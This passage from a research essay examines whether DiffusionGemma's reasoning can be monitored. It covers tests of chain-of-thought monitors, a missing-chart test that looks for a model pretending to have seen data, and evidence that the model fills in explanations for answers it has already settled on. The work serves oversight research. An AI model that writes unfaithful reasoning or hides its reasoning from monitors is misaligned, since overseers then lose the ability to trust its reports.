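Their paper doesn't discuss DiffusionGemma, and their argument probably applies less well to that model than the ranking suggests. They assume that training applies one denoising step to damaged text and compares the result with real text. They warn in a footnote that training on several steps at once would also push the intermediate states to be useful to later steps, regardless of how those states look to a person. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model's second training stage combines reinforcement learning with a method for reducing the number of denoising steps, and it rewards the quality of the sampler's final output. By their own reasoning, this should move DiffusionGemma down the ranking, towards the reasoning models.

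Under the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, DiffusionGemma would probably fail even if the matrix passed on only the most likely token at each position, a consequence they don't discuss. The model would still add that token's transformed vector to the vector of the token on the canvas, and the rule excludes sums of token vectors. Oddly, the model might pass if the program instead wrote the likely tokens out as a second block of text for the network to read, even though it would be receiving the same words.

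The disagreement would matter less if blends could be shown to mean what their words suggest. The letter-shift experiment offers some support, since adding probability to H made K more likely, just as a reader of the list would expect. A broader version would adapt the question-answering test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose:

1. Stop DiffusionGemma partway through many different tasks and print the leading candidates at each position.
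2. Ask a person or another model to predict how the next predictions would change if one candidate disappeared.
3. Remove that candidate, run the next step, and compare the change with the forecast.

Accurate forecasts across many tasks would show that the words in the blend behave like ordinary words. Poor forecasts would support the view that a blend is a different kind of data even when every word in it is familiar, but they could also mean that the network is reacting to the unfamiliar edit.

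### Monitoring the finished text

Monitors in use today mostly read finished text. Engels and colleagues therefore also tested whether a monitor can work out what DiffusionGemma is doing from its written reasoning and answer alone. They used an existing set of tests of three types:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. The monitor has to tell from the response whether the change influenced the model.
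- Process tests use problems that require a particular method, such as a named theorem, and check whether the monitor can find evidence of it.
- Outcome tests use tasks where misbehaviour is identifiable by design. In one, the model has to answer questions about a chart that the testers have removed, and the monitor looks for signs that it is pretending to have seen it.

The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that caught 80% of the true cases and cleared 90% of the others would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

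DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on the six of twelve datasets where they could be compared. On five of the others, at least one of the models reacted too little to the changed prompt for a monitor to have anything to detect. On the missing-chart test, the only outcome test available, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. DiffusionGemma writes shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test, which should, if anything, have lowered its score, since earlier work with the same tests found longer chains easier to monitor.

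Engels and colleagues point out that these responses span many canvases, and that the model works autoregressively from one canvas to the next. The tests therefore provide little evidence about reasoning that starts and finishes within one canvas, which is where the carried vectors operate. The result also doesn't provide evidence about whether the matrix is readable, since the monitor never saw it.

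The follow-up study tested whether DiffusionGemma's answers depend on the reasoning it writes in the same canvas. The problems varied in difficulty and included trick questions, counting and hard arithmetic. The researchers replaced some of the reasoning tokens with random ones, kept those in place at every step, and recorded how often the answer changed. On easy problems the answer rarely changed, and in normal runs it had usually settled before the reasoning did. On hard problems the answer changed more often and settled only after the reasoning. The model therefore seems to have filled in an explanation on easy problems for an answer it already had. Autoregressive models can do this too, so the same problems would have to be run on Gemma to tell whether diffusion makes it more common.

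Engels and colleagues list single-canvas monitoring and giving the monitor the leading intermediate tokens as open problems. One experiment could address both. A monitor would judge answers shorter than 256 tokens, first from the finished text alone and then with the printed candidates from every step added. If its score rose, the intermediate states would hold readable information that the final text omits. A third monitor, given only the saved canvases, would separate what the vectors add from what is already readable on the canvas. At the average of 12 steps, even one candidate per position comes to 3,072 tokens per canvas, 12 times as many as in the finished text.
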